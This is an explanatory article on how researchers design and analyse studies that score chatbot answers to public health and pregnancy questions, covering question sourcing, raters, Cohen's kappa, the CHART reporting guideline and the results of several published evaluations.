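# How chatbot answers to public health and pregnancy questions are tested for accuracy and readability

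## How a study of chatbot health answers is put together

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a conversational program built on a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. People ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines, vaccines and pregnancy. Since 2023, researchers, many of them clinicians, have tested whether the answers are correct, complete, safe and easy to read. In the usual study, researchers put a fixed list of questions to one or more chatbots, save the replies and have a small group of people score them.

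More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at 230 million in June. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about health. These counts include questions about insurance and appointments as well as symptoms, so they overstate how much people use ChatGPT for medical questions. Even so, if each of those 300 million people asked only one question a week and one answer in a thousand contained an error, 300,000 people would receive an answer with an error every week.

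To follow a study from start to finish, suppose someone types this question: "I'm 32 weeks pregnant and have had a bad headache since last night. What can I take for it?" A good answer has two parts. The first is that paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is the usual painkiller in pregnancy, and ibuprofen should be avoided at this stage. The second is that a severe headache in the second half of pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a blood-pressure disorder that can kill mother and baby, so this person needs a medical check the same day.

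### Choosing the questions

Test questions can come from search data, patients' posts, the question-and-answer pages of professional societies, clinical guidelines, or clinicians who write down what they are asked in practice. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies that were in medical databases by October 2023. Questions came from expert opinion in 43 of them, society websites in 28 and guidelines in 24. Fewer studies used patients' own words, with 12 taking questions from websites or forums where patients post and 8 from social media. Another 37 did not report a source.

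Newer studies often base their questions on Google Trends, which shows what people search for on Google. For *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, a July 2026 study of irritable bowel syndrome, gastroenterologists then refined the wording. *Performance of large language models in reporting oral health concerns* covered the mouth problems that follow treatment for head and neck cancer, a topic with no existing list of common questions. Two examiners therefore asked ChatGPT and Gemini what patients ask most often, then put the resulting 40 questions to eight models.

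The source of the questions affects what a study tests. On a society's website, the headache question might read "Which pain relievers are safe in pregnancy?" That version contains no symptom, so a chatbot can answer it perfectly without recognizing that something may be wrong. A forum post might run to a paragraph and mention blurred vision halfway down. But forum posts have their own bias. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a systematic review of 15 studies of empathy, found that four had relied on Reddit, whose health forums often attract people in desperate circumstances who struggle to get timely care. Seven others used questions that someone had selected, which introduces that person's idea of what patients want to know.

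### Choosing the model and collecting the answers

Most researchers test ChatGPT. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people scored language models' answers. ChatGPT appeared in 70 of them, Google's models in 25, and Claude and Microsoft's Copilot in 9 each. ChatGPT is also widely used for health information. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* cites a January 2026 survey in which 84% of US consumers who used AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini.

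Yang and colleagues class 45 of the 71 studies as "public health" and 26 as "clinical". They count a study as public health if the chatbot's answers are meant for lay people, whatever the subject, so the category includes studies of root canal retreatment, hip arthroscopy and spinal fusion surgery as well as a study of maternal health. The clinical studies are about help for professionals, for example with diagnosis or treatment decisions.

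A name like "ChatGPT" does not fully identify what the researchers tested. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a 2026 study of parents' questions about vitamin D, warns that the company may change the model behind the name. Researchers can also use either the consumer app or website, as patients do, or the programming interface (API), and the two routes can produce different answers. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, on Chinese-language questions about lost vision, used the API and recorded model identifiers, access routes and dates during the study. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* tested the public products and limits its findings to the period when the researchers asked their questions.

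Researchers need rules for collecting the chatbots' answers. For *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, one trained investigator in Lanzhou, China, submitted every question to eight chatbots between 1 and 10 February 2026. The investigator used the chatbots' official websites, copied each question unaltered from a standard list, and kept the order of the models and the browser settings the same.

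For the headache question, a researcher would open a new chat so that earlier messages could not influence the reply, paste in the question and save the whole answer. A careful researcher would repeat this several times. Suppose four replies out of five mention pre-eclampsia and the fifth does not. A researcher who asked only once would probably report that the chatbot warns about pre-eclampsia, without knowing that it sometimes leaves the warning out.

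### Fixing the reference standard

To score accuracy, raters compare the chatbot's answer with a reference standard, which can be a clinical guideline, an answer that experts have agreed on, or the rater's own knowledge. Huo and colleagues found that in 89 of the 137 studies, the investigators judged the answers by their own opinion alone. Only 21 studies used guideline recommendations.

A written standard lets a reader check the scoring. In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, the researchers derived 20 questions from guidelines and supplied a list matching each question to its guideline. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, on vegetarian and vegan diets, used reference answers fixed in advance. Questions derived from guidelines are limited to those a guideline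 answers, so a chatbot's performance on them is weak evidence of how it handles the many questions people ask that guidelines don't cover.

For the headache question, the standard might list four points: paracetamol is suitable, ibuprofen is not, the headache may be a sign of pre-eclampsia, and the person should contact a maternity unit today. Without such a list, one obstetrician may treat the warning about pre-eclampsia as the most important part of the answer, while another may take the question to be only about painkillers and give full marks to a reply that covers nothing else.

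### Choosing raters and a scale

The panels that rate answers are usually small. Of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues surveyed, 47 had five or fewer raters, and 22 of those had only one or two. Most panels consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. Nine studies mixed clinicians with other people, such as patients, students or members of the public, and all nine evaluated answers meant for lay readers.

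With a panel of two, one strict rater can change the result a good deal. Some raters also score qualities they are poorly placed to judge. An obstetrician can tell whether the headache answer is correct, but can only guess whether a worried person without medical training would understand it. Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians scored comprehensibility or empathy on patients' behalf.

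The most common instrument, used in 24 studies, was a five-point Likert scale, on which a rater might score an answer from 1 for "completely wrong" to 5 for "completely right". Another 23 studies used a rubric the researchers wrote themselves, and 14 combined methods. Only 2 relied solely on published quality checklists such as DISCERN and PEMAT, which were designed for leaflets and websites.

A home-made scale can fit the subject closely, but scores from different home-made scales do not form a common body of evidence. Some studies reported that raters had trouble telling neighbouring points on the scale apart. Studies also used the same label for different things. One defined "usefulness" in a way that was closer to relevance, while others used the word to mean completeness or clarity. Five studies gave no definitions.

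### What the scores measure

A chatbot might answer the headache question by saying that paracetamol is the usual choice and advising the person to avoid ibuprofen, drink some water and rest. Every statement in that reply is correct, so a study that measured only accuracy would count it as a success. But the reply is incomplete because it doesn't mention the possibility of pre-eclampsia. It may also be unsafe, since a person with pre-eclampsia who follows it will take a tablet and go to bed instead of seeking medical help.

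The table shows how often the studies in Yang and colleagues' review looked at each quality.

| Quality | What it means for the headache answer | Studies assessing it (of 71) | Studies of answers for lay people (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the statements about the two painkillers correct? | 56 | 33 |
| Completeness | Does it include the warning about pre-eclampsia? | 37 | 26 |
| Understandability | Would a lay reader follow it? | 27 | 20 |
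| Safety | Could someone come to harm by acting on it? | 18 | 14 |
| Repeat consistency | Does the same advice come back when the question is asked again? | 8 | 6 |

Fewer than a third of the studies of answers for lay people assessed safety, and about one in eight assessed repeat consistency. Ten of the 45 scored the potential for harm, but none separately scored whether an answer gave suitable warnings. A rater could still mark an answer as less complete for omitting a warning if the reference standard included that warning.

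Readability is narrower than understandability. A formula uses features such as word and sentence length to calculate a reading grade level, an estimate of the US school grade a person needs to have reached to read the text. It requires no rater and does not measure whether the content is true. The short reply about paracetamol would probably get a very low grade level, which means it is easy to read.

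"Reliability" has several meanings in this literature. Some papers use it for rater agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same answer the same score. Others use it for repeat consistency, whether a chatbot gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Yang and colleagues use it for overall trustworthiness, which includes accuracy, safety and other qualities. The irritable bowel study, *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, examined single replies for information quality and the transparency of their sources, but did not test repeat consistency. A reader who sees "high reliability" in an abstract has to check the methods to learn which of these the researchers measured.

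### Analysing the scores

Researchers then average the scores, compare the chatbots and check whether the raters agree. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raters can agree and still be wrong, as when two obstetricians both read the headache question as one about painkillers and both miss the omission.

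An average score can hide an unsafe answer, so it helps to count unsafe answers separately. A chatbot that scores 5 on nineteen questions and 1 on the twentieth has a mean of 4.8 out of 5, even if the twentieth was the headache question. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* included a separate count of unsafe answers for five chatbots and 61 questions. The statistical test showed no overall difference in safety between the chatbots, but all five produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content.

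A study with a short question list can also miss unsafe answers. If it finds none among 20, the true rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at the usual 95% level of confidence. That calculation assumes that the 20 questions are a random sample of what people ask, which they hardly ever are. Short lists also make differences between chatbots uncertain, and the bacterial vaginosis study states that its results do not establish a stable ranking.

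### What published studies leave out

Readers need to know which model answered, when, and who scored the replies to repeat or judge a study. Huo and colleagues found that much of this information was missing from their 137 studies, only one of which fully described the model version. The studies also seldom reported blinding, which means hiding from raters which chatbot produced an answer so that their opinion of a brand cannot affect the score.

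Their review became the basis for CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool. In *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, the CHART Collaborative (2025) drew 120 candidate items from the review. The items went through two rounds of surveys completed by 531 people, including clinicians, AI researchers, journal editors and patients. A panel of 48 then agreed on 12 items with 39 subitems. The table lists some of these items beside the gaps that Huo and colleagues found.

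| Detail | Studies that reported it (of 137) | What CHART asks authors to state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 1 in full; 59 gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Name, version and date of release or last update |
| Date of the queries | 54 | Day, month and year |
| Place of the queries | 5 | City and country |
| Full text of the questions | 93 | The questions as submitted |
| Full text of the answers | 65 | All answers |
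| Number of raters | 97 | Number and characteristics |
| Blinding | 16 | Whether raters knew which chatbot they were scoring |
| Sample size calculation | 3 | How the authors arrived at the sample size |
| Repeated queries as a check | 3 | Any evaluation of whether answers were reproducible |

Under CHART, studies should also report how the chatbot was accessed, where the questions came from, the reference standard, any patient involvement, and the results of any check for harmful, biased or misleading answers. CHART covers studies that query a chatbot and evaluate the replies, but not randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time.

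The figures from Huo and colleagues cover the field's first year, when ChatGPT was new and no guideline existed. The 2026 studies that cite CHART commonly give exact dates, places and model labels, but they are a favourable sample because the researchers knew about the guideline.

### What a reporting guideline cannot repair

CHART covers what authors report. The CHART Collaborative states that it is not a tool for appraising a study's quality, and that no such tool exists yet for this kind of research. A weak study can therefore satisfy it. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram* is the completed form for a study of five chatbots and 450 responses. The authors entered "N/A" for the reference standard, explaining that they had not used one, and zero for repeat queries. These entries are honest and help the reader, but the study still lacks an external standard of correctness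 and any measure of repeat consistency. The irritable bowel study also followed CHART and reported that it had not tested reproducibility.

Authors also cannot report information they do not have. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots*, on brain injury and concussion, lists the label, date and place for each of the five products it tested in June 2026, but the model entry for Copilot reads "Not publicly disclosed". *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, on a condition of the foreskin, followed the CHART checklist only as far as the researchers' surviving records allowed. If researchers first use a checklist when they write the paper, it is too late to recover a date that nobody recorded.

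Nobody seems to have audited how fully chatbot studies follow CHART. The CHART Collaborative expects reporting to improve, because it became more complete after earlier guidelines appeared. Evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that adherence may be patchy. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which introduces a checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites a review in which 211 of 216 such studies referred to no reporting standard. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* measured trials against CONSORT-AI, an established guideline for trials of AI. Nearly all the trials (98.6%) stated the intended use of the AI in the title or abstract, but only 36.5% fully reported an analysis of the system's errors, and none described how they dealt with poor-quality input data.

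## Clinicians rate answers to public health questions

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Responses to Public Health Questions* (Ayers, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT with 23 requests for help with health and personal problems. The researchers put the questions to ChatGPT on 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released it. They copied the questions word for word from earlier tests of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Fourteen questions were about addiction, and three each were about violence, mental health and physical health. Most took the form "I am smoking; can you help me quit?"

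Two of the authors independently judged whether each ChatGPT reply responded to the question, was evidence-based, and referred the person to a specific resource, such as a named hotline. ChatGPT responded to all 23 questions. The raters judged 21 replies (91%) to be evidence-based but found a referral in only 5 (22%). The reply about smoking, for instance, followed the steps in a US government guide, such as setting a quit date and using nicotine replacement, but named no service that helps people quit.

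The same replies therefore score 91% or 22%, depending on whether a good answer has to include a referral. The score also depends on the mix of questions. Marijuana appears three times in the list, as "marijuana", "pot" and "weed", and all 14 addiction replies counted as evidence-based. Two of the three physical health replies did not, including the reply to "I am having a heart attack; can you help me?" If the four subjects had equal weight, the evidence-based share would be 83%.

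ChatGPT was far better than voice assistants at recognising questions. In a study published in 2020, five voice assistants were tested on the same 14 addiction questions, and together they recognised 5% of the questions and made one referral. ChatGPT scored 100% on recognition and made two referrals. Ayers and colleagues give "91% recognition" for ChatGPT in this comparison, but 91% is the share of its replies to all 23 questions that were evidence-based.

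One of the 23 questions was "My head hurts; can you help me?" ChatGPT suggested acetaminophen, ibuprofen or aspirin, along with water, rest and a visit to a health care provider if the pain was severe or persistent. The raters passed this reply, which is reasonable advice for most adults. But someone 32 weeks pregnant who asked the same question would also have been offered ibuprofen, which is generally advised against at that stage. A rater who expects a chatbot to ask about pregnancy before recommending a painkiller would fail the reply.

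### Chatbot replies against physicians' replies

The better-known study of that year, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), randomly sampled 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public. In December 2022, the researchers put each question to ChatGPT in a new session. Three licensed health professionals then read each question with the physician's reply and ChatGPT's. To blind them, the researchers randomised the order of the replies and removed phrases that revealed the source, such as a statement that the writer was an AI.

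The raters chose the better reply and scored both on five-point scales for quality ("very poor" to "very good") and empathy ("not empathetic" to "very empathetic"). They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' replies. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. They did not separately check whether the replies' statements were true, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy.

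ChatGPT's replies may have scored higher partly because they were longer. They averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, which left more room for detail and sympathy. The physicians' longer replies scored better than their short ones, but still below ChatGPT's. In *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) took ten exchanges from a health record system and asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human had. This makes the comparison fairer, but the replies differ from those an ordinary user would get.

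Longer answers do not always get better ratings. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to questions about medicines. The physicians' replies got better ratings, although their median length was 77 words and ChatGPT's was 186.

The choice of comparison is a more serious problem. A physician on Reddit is a volunteer who has never met the patient, cannot see the medical record and may write only a line or two in a hurry. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, repeated the comparison using newer models and ratings of ten qualities. On nine of the ten, at least 45% of the ratings of the physicians' Reddit replies were negative. GPT-5 received more than 90% positive ratings on seven qualities and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine. The chatbots did well, but outscoring replies that were rated this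 poorly is weak evidence about how a chatbot compares with a patient's own doctor.

Blinding may also fail. In the study of medicines questions, the three evaluators recognised the chatbot's replies in 98.6% to 100% of cases. Recognising the author may affect a rater's score. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the forum comparison with online participants, who also preferred the chatbot's replies. But they gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. If clinicians share that bias, raters who recognised ChatGPT's replies in 2023 would have given them lower scores, so failed blinding probably doesn't explain its lead.

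### A stress test of five chatbots

Unlike the two 2023 studies of ChatGPT, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller, Marcon and colleagues, 2026) used questions written to push chatbots towards misinformation or advice that a patient should not follow. In February 2025 the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, ten on each of five subjects where misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

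Two experts in each subject graded the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic, using criteria fixed in advance. The publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines answers in either problematic grade as those that could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The experts checked the answers for accuracy, completeness and false balance, which means presenting scientific and unscientific claims as if they had similar support. An answer about the carnivore diet might be problematic because it gives testimonials the same weight as trials, even if it contains no false statements.

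Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly). Answers about vaccines and cancer were the best, and those about nutrition were the worst, followed by athletic performance and stem cells. The differences were large. Vaccines scored –2.57 and nutrition +4.35 on a scale where zero means the number of problematic answers expected if subject made no difference.

The form of the question also had a strong effect. Closed questions often had one correct answer, while open questions usually called for a list. Open questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half the questions were open, 32% of the answers to open questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% of the answers to closed ones. This makes sense because a question such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" prompts the chatbot to name supplements, even though many people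 need none.

The five chatbots did not differ significantly overall. Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected by chance (p = 0.038), but this is weak evidence because it is one result among comparisons across five chatbots and three grades. According to BMJ Group's release, 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined, a difference far too large to be consistent with the non-significant overall result, so 29 is probably Grok's total for both problematic grades.

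The chatbots rarely expressed doubt and declined to answer only twice. The references they gave when asked had a median completeness score of 40%, and fabricated citations kept every chatbot from producing a fully accurate list. The answers were at a university student's reading level, according to a standard readability formula.

### What a stress test estimates

It is fair to object that the researchers wrote the questions to draw out bad answers and that the models are old. These objections affect different uses of the result.

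The first matters to anyone who reads "half" as the chance of getting a bad answer. A stress test estimates how often a model fails on questions chosen because they are likely to make it fail. The everyday rate also depends on how common such questions are. If a share *s* of everyday questions resemble the stress test, and the model fails on a proportion *a* of those and *b* of all others, then:

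everyday failure rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If a model fails on 50% of stress-test questions and 4% of others, its overall failure rate is 6.3% when one everyday question in twenty resembles the stress test, and 13.2% when one in five does. Tiller and colleagues measured something close to the failure rate on stress-test questions. They did not measure the failure rate on other questions or the share of everyday questions that resemble the stress test, and they acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

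News coverage often missed this distinction. *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that half of the answers to "medically related questions" were inaccurate and incomplete. The article left out how the questions were selected and replaced "problematic" with a stronger claim, since an answer could be problematic without being inaccurate.

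However, the questions were ones that people do ask. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists examples such as "Does eating sugar cause cancer?" and "What are the risks of vaccinating my children?" The people who ask such questions are often the ones most exposed to misinformation, so a high failure rate is a real problem even if these questions are a small part of the total.

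Accuracy figures on the same subjects are very different when the questions are easier and the test of correctness is simpler. In *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* (2023), experts judged only whether answers to questions from the US National Cancer Institute's page on cancer myths were accurate, and they accepted 96.9% of ChatGPT's answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the World Health Organization's 11 vaccination myths and reported 85.4% accuracy. Myths on official lists have well-known rebuttals, which probably appear many times in a model's training data.

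Researchers can also choose questions that favour the chatbot. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, on weight-loss operations, deliberately used general questions that its researchers expected chatbots to answer correctly. Raters gave 76% of the chatbots' answers the top score, for being both accurate and comprehensive, and the chatbots outscored the human experts. Neither this 76% success rate nor the 49.6% error rate measures how chatbots perform in everyday use.

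According to Hedrih, the researchers tested Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022, so it was already more than two years old at the time. The results were published fourteen months after the test, in April 2026, and can't be applied to later versions of these chatbots.

Newer models can also do worse than older ones on some questions. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* reports a stress test in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts. Reviewers judged 25.8% of GPT-3.5's responses inappropriate, compared with 16% of GPT-4's and 20.4% of those from the later GPT-4o. Of the responses that had been appropriate with GPT-3.5, 21.5% were inappropriate in the updated models. Stress tests are useful for finding such reversals because researchers can rerun the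 same difficult prompts whenever a company changes its model.

### Questions people type into a search engine

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, used questions closer to everyday use. They collected 222 questions that a search engine suggests to its users, covering internal medicine, children's health and women's health, including 19 on pregnancy and 25 on breastfeeding. Questions such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" and "How should I treat pregnancy acne?" are short and leave out most of what a doctor would want to know.

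Between September and December 2024, the researchers entered each question into the public websites of four chatbots, without further instructions. Fifteen physicians judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated an answer acceptable if it was as good as one a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write, and problematic otherwise. They also marked what was wrong with each problematic answer. It might be unsafe, contain false or outdated content, omit something critical, fail to ask a critical question about the patient, or be badly written.

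| Chatbot | Problematic | Unsafe | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7.7% | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 (15 answers from Llama 3.0) | 43.2% | 13.1% | 3.38 |

Gemini's 7.7% follows from the paper's chi-square test of unsafe answers. Every chatbot gave fewer than half as many "unsafe" answers as "problematic" ones. Llama had the most problematic answers by a wide margin, but GPT-4o had one more unsafe answer than Llama.

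The most common fault was not asking about the patient. All four chatbots did badly on "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?", because a proper answer has to account for how far along the pregnancy is. The likely causes of bleeding early in the first trimester are very different from those in the third. When asked about sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o accepted that the pain was sciatica and didn't mention that back pain can be a sign of preterm labour.

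Other answers were dangerous as written. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could express milk from the affected breast and feed it to her baby, which could give the baby an often fatal infection. More than one chatbot recommended giving infants water, which can also kill them.

The chatbots mostly failed on different questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 of the 222 questions, and all four gave problematic answers to only nine. For the other 133, whether someone got an acceptable answer depended on which chatbot they used.

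This is better evidence about ordinary use than a stress test, but it isn't an everyday error rate. The researchers left out questions that only seek knowledge, such as whether adults can catch a disease from a child, because advice is more likely to cause harm when someone acts on it. People may also write longer messages to a chatbot than to a search engine and include details that these questions lacked. Both differences could make the everyday error rate lower than the study's. However, all 222 questions had correct spelling and grammar, which many real messages do not, and this could make the everyday rate higher.

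Only one physician judged each answer, but the same physician judged all four chatbots' answers to a question, so the comparison between chatbots is fairly sound. The percentages depend more on how strict each physician was. Suppose three physicians read the same 100 answers, and 15 are flagged as potentially harmful by only one physician each and another 3 by two. The rate of potentially harmful answers is then 18% if one objection is enough and 3% if a majority is required. One physician chosen at random from the three would flag about 7% on average.

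### Ratings of newer models

Few studies with clinician-rated answers cover models from 2026, and those that do often deal with a single condition. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, put 11 questions about a wrist injury to ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity. Eight of the 44 answers (18.2%) contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini. None met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice.

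These results can be read as showing that nearly one in five answers was wrong or that none was dangerous. The second reading needs some caution because, with only 44 answers, the true rate of harmful ones could still be about one in fifteen. A chatbot also has fewer chances to cause serious harm when answering questions about a wrist injury than about bleeding in pregnancy or a newborn with a fever.

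*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, published in September 2026, had a larger sample and a riskier subject, nerve pain caused by diabetes. Patients may take strong medicines, and a foot wound they cannot feel may become infected. Five reviewers judged 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, and found 28 (9.3%) unsafe.

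That falls between the 5.0% that Draelos and colleagues found for Claude in 2024 and the 13.5% they found for GPT-4o. We can't tell from either comparison whether chatbots have become safer, because the questions, the raters and the definition of "unsafe" all changed along with the models. To measure progress, someone would have to put the same 222 questions to current chatbots and have physicians judge the old and new answers together, without knowing which were which.

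## Clinicians rate answers to pregnancy questions

*Accuracy and Readability of GPT-4o Responses to Top Pregnancy FAQs* (Arora, Zayat and Doulaveris, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the 50 pregnancy questions that people in the United States searched for most on Google in April 2025. The researchers asked each question twice in identical wording, with the model's temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, so this setting should give the most repeatable answers. Two clinicians in maternal-fetal medicine, the specialty that looks after high-risk pregnancies, then graded the 100 answers without seeing each other's grades.

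The study is a conference abstract, too short to include the questions or the answers. But it reports how often the clinicians agreed on each grade, so readers can subtract to find how often they disagreed.

| Grade | Ratings (of 200) | Answers given this grade by both clinicians | Answers given this grade by only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive and accurate | 147 (73.5%) | 57 | 33 |
| Accurate but incomplete | 38 (19%) | 7 | 24 |
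| Mixed correct and incorrect | 15 (7.5%) | 3 | 9 |
| Completely incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all 33 disagreements, one specialist gave the answer the top grade, comprehensive and accurate. In nine of them, the other specialist found something incorrect.

At least one of the two specialists found something incorrect in 12 of GPT-4o's 100 answers, and both did in three. Arora and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o "produced zero outright errors" therefore holds only for answers that were wrong from start to finish. The specialists disagreed on 33 answers and both marked down another ten, so 43 failed to get the top grade from both. The researchers write that one answer in three failed to satisfy both specialists, but that figure counts only the disagreements.

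The two answers to the same question differed materially for 37 of the 50 questions, even at temperature 0. The differences came from added detail, with no contradictions, but that detail can include warning signs. For example, one reply to the headache question could mention pre-eclampsia while another leaves it out. Arora and colleagues advise clinicians who use GPT-4o to draft patient material to generate two answers, merge them and add warning signs. Someone asking at home normally reads only one answer and can't know what another would have added.

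### How far the two specialists agreed

The clinicians gave the same grade to 67 of the 100 answers. Since both gave the top grade to most answers, they would often have matched by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The usual formula appears in *Inter- and intraobserver agreement of three classification systems for lateral clavicle fractures*, a study of how specialists classify broken collarbones:

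κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*꜀) / (1 − *P*꜀)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.67, and *P*꜀ is the agreement expected by chance. To find *P*꜀, imagine that both clinicians handed out grades at random, in the proportions they actually used. Both would choose the top grade for 0.735² = 54% of answers. They would match on "incomplete" for 0.19² = 3.6% and on "mixed" for 0.075² = 0.6%. These add up to 0.58, so:

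κ = (0.67 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.21

Random grading would have produced about 58 matches, which left room for 42 more. The clinicians achieved nine of those 42.

Cohen's formula for kappa uses each rater's own proportions of grades. The abstract reports only the pooled proportions, but using them gives the published kappa of 0.21. The two clinicians must therefore have given the top grade about equally often, so they disagreed because they found fault with different answers, not because one was much stricter.

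On a common scale, a kappa of 0 to 0.20 is "slight" agreement and 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". One fewer match would have moved this result from "fair" to "slight", so the label deserves little weight.

Kappa is low here partly because the grades were one-sided. If the clinicians had used three grades equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.33, and the same 67 matches would have given a kappa of about 0.5. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners gave yes-or-no verdicts on 60 eyes and agreed on 53 of them (88%). When 52 of the agreements were "yes" and one was "no", kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that 27 of the agreements were "yes" and 26 were "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

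*High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that grades can be one-sided because one category really is much more common or because a rater tends to choose it. In a chatbot study, most answers may be good or the raters may be lenient, and kappa cannot show which is true.

In *Artificial Intelligence Supported Digital Counseling in Pregnancy* (Tayarer and Kangal, 2026), two obstetricians rated ChatGPT-3.5's replies to 40 pregnancy scenarios, and the researchers sorted their overall scores into low, moderate and high quality. The obstetricians agreed on the category in 90% of scenarios, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. These figures imply chance agreement of about 88%, so nearly all the scores must have fallen into one category. With so few scores outside it, the study could hardly test whether the obstetricians would agree on a bad answer.

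A more informative measure is how often both raters give an answer the same bad grade. Of the 31 answers that at least one clinician in the GPT-4o study graded as incomplete, both did so for seven. Of the 12 that at least one graded as containing something incorrect, both did so for three. The low kappa therefore isn't just a statistical artefact, because the specialists agreed fairly well on which answers were good but poorly on which had faults.

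Agreement between raters may also depend on how difficult the case is. *AI Decision-Making Performance in Maternal–Fetal Medicine* (2025), which tested AI on clinicians' decisions rather than patients' questions, found that raters agreed more on simple cases covered by guidelines than on complex ones.

Some researchers resolve disagreements between raters before they publish. In *ChatGPT-3.5 Versus Google Bard*, Khromchenko, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) individually graded answers to 12 common pregnancy questions, then agreed on a single verdict for each, "acceptable" or "not acceptable". An answer had to be both correct and complete to pass, and only about half of ChatGPT-3.5's answers did in 2023. Discussion can catch an error that one rater missed, but if the paper reports only the final verdict, readers can't tell how much the raters disagreed at first.

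### The same answers, counted differently

The published figure also depends on whether researchers count ratings, answers or questions. In the GPT-4o study, the published 73.5% is the share of the 200 individual ratings that were the top grade. Of the answers themselves, 57% got the top grade from both clinicians and 90% got it from at least one.

Antelo and colleagues found a wider gap in a conference abstract covered in Healio's *ChatGPT ‘should be used with caution’ for common pregnancy questions* (2025). They wrote seven questions on each of four subjects: gestational diabetes, pre-eclampsia, restricted fetal growth and low amniotic fluid. They asked ChatGPT each of the 28 questions three times, producing 84 answers. Healio gives the version as "ChatGPT 3.0", probably meaning GPT-3.5, the model behind the first public ChatGPT. One maternal-fetal medicine physician reviewed every answer.

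| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions with at least one satisfactory answer in three attempts | 93% |
| Questions with satisfactory answers every time | 47% |
| Questions with satisfactory answers and no misinformation every time | 25% |
| Answers that were satisfactory and free of misinformation | 61% |
| Answers that contained misinformation | 27% |

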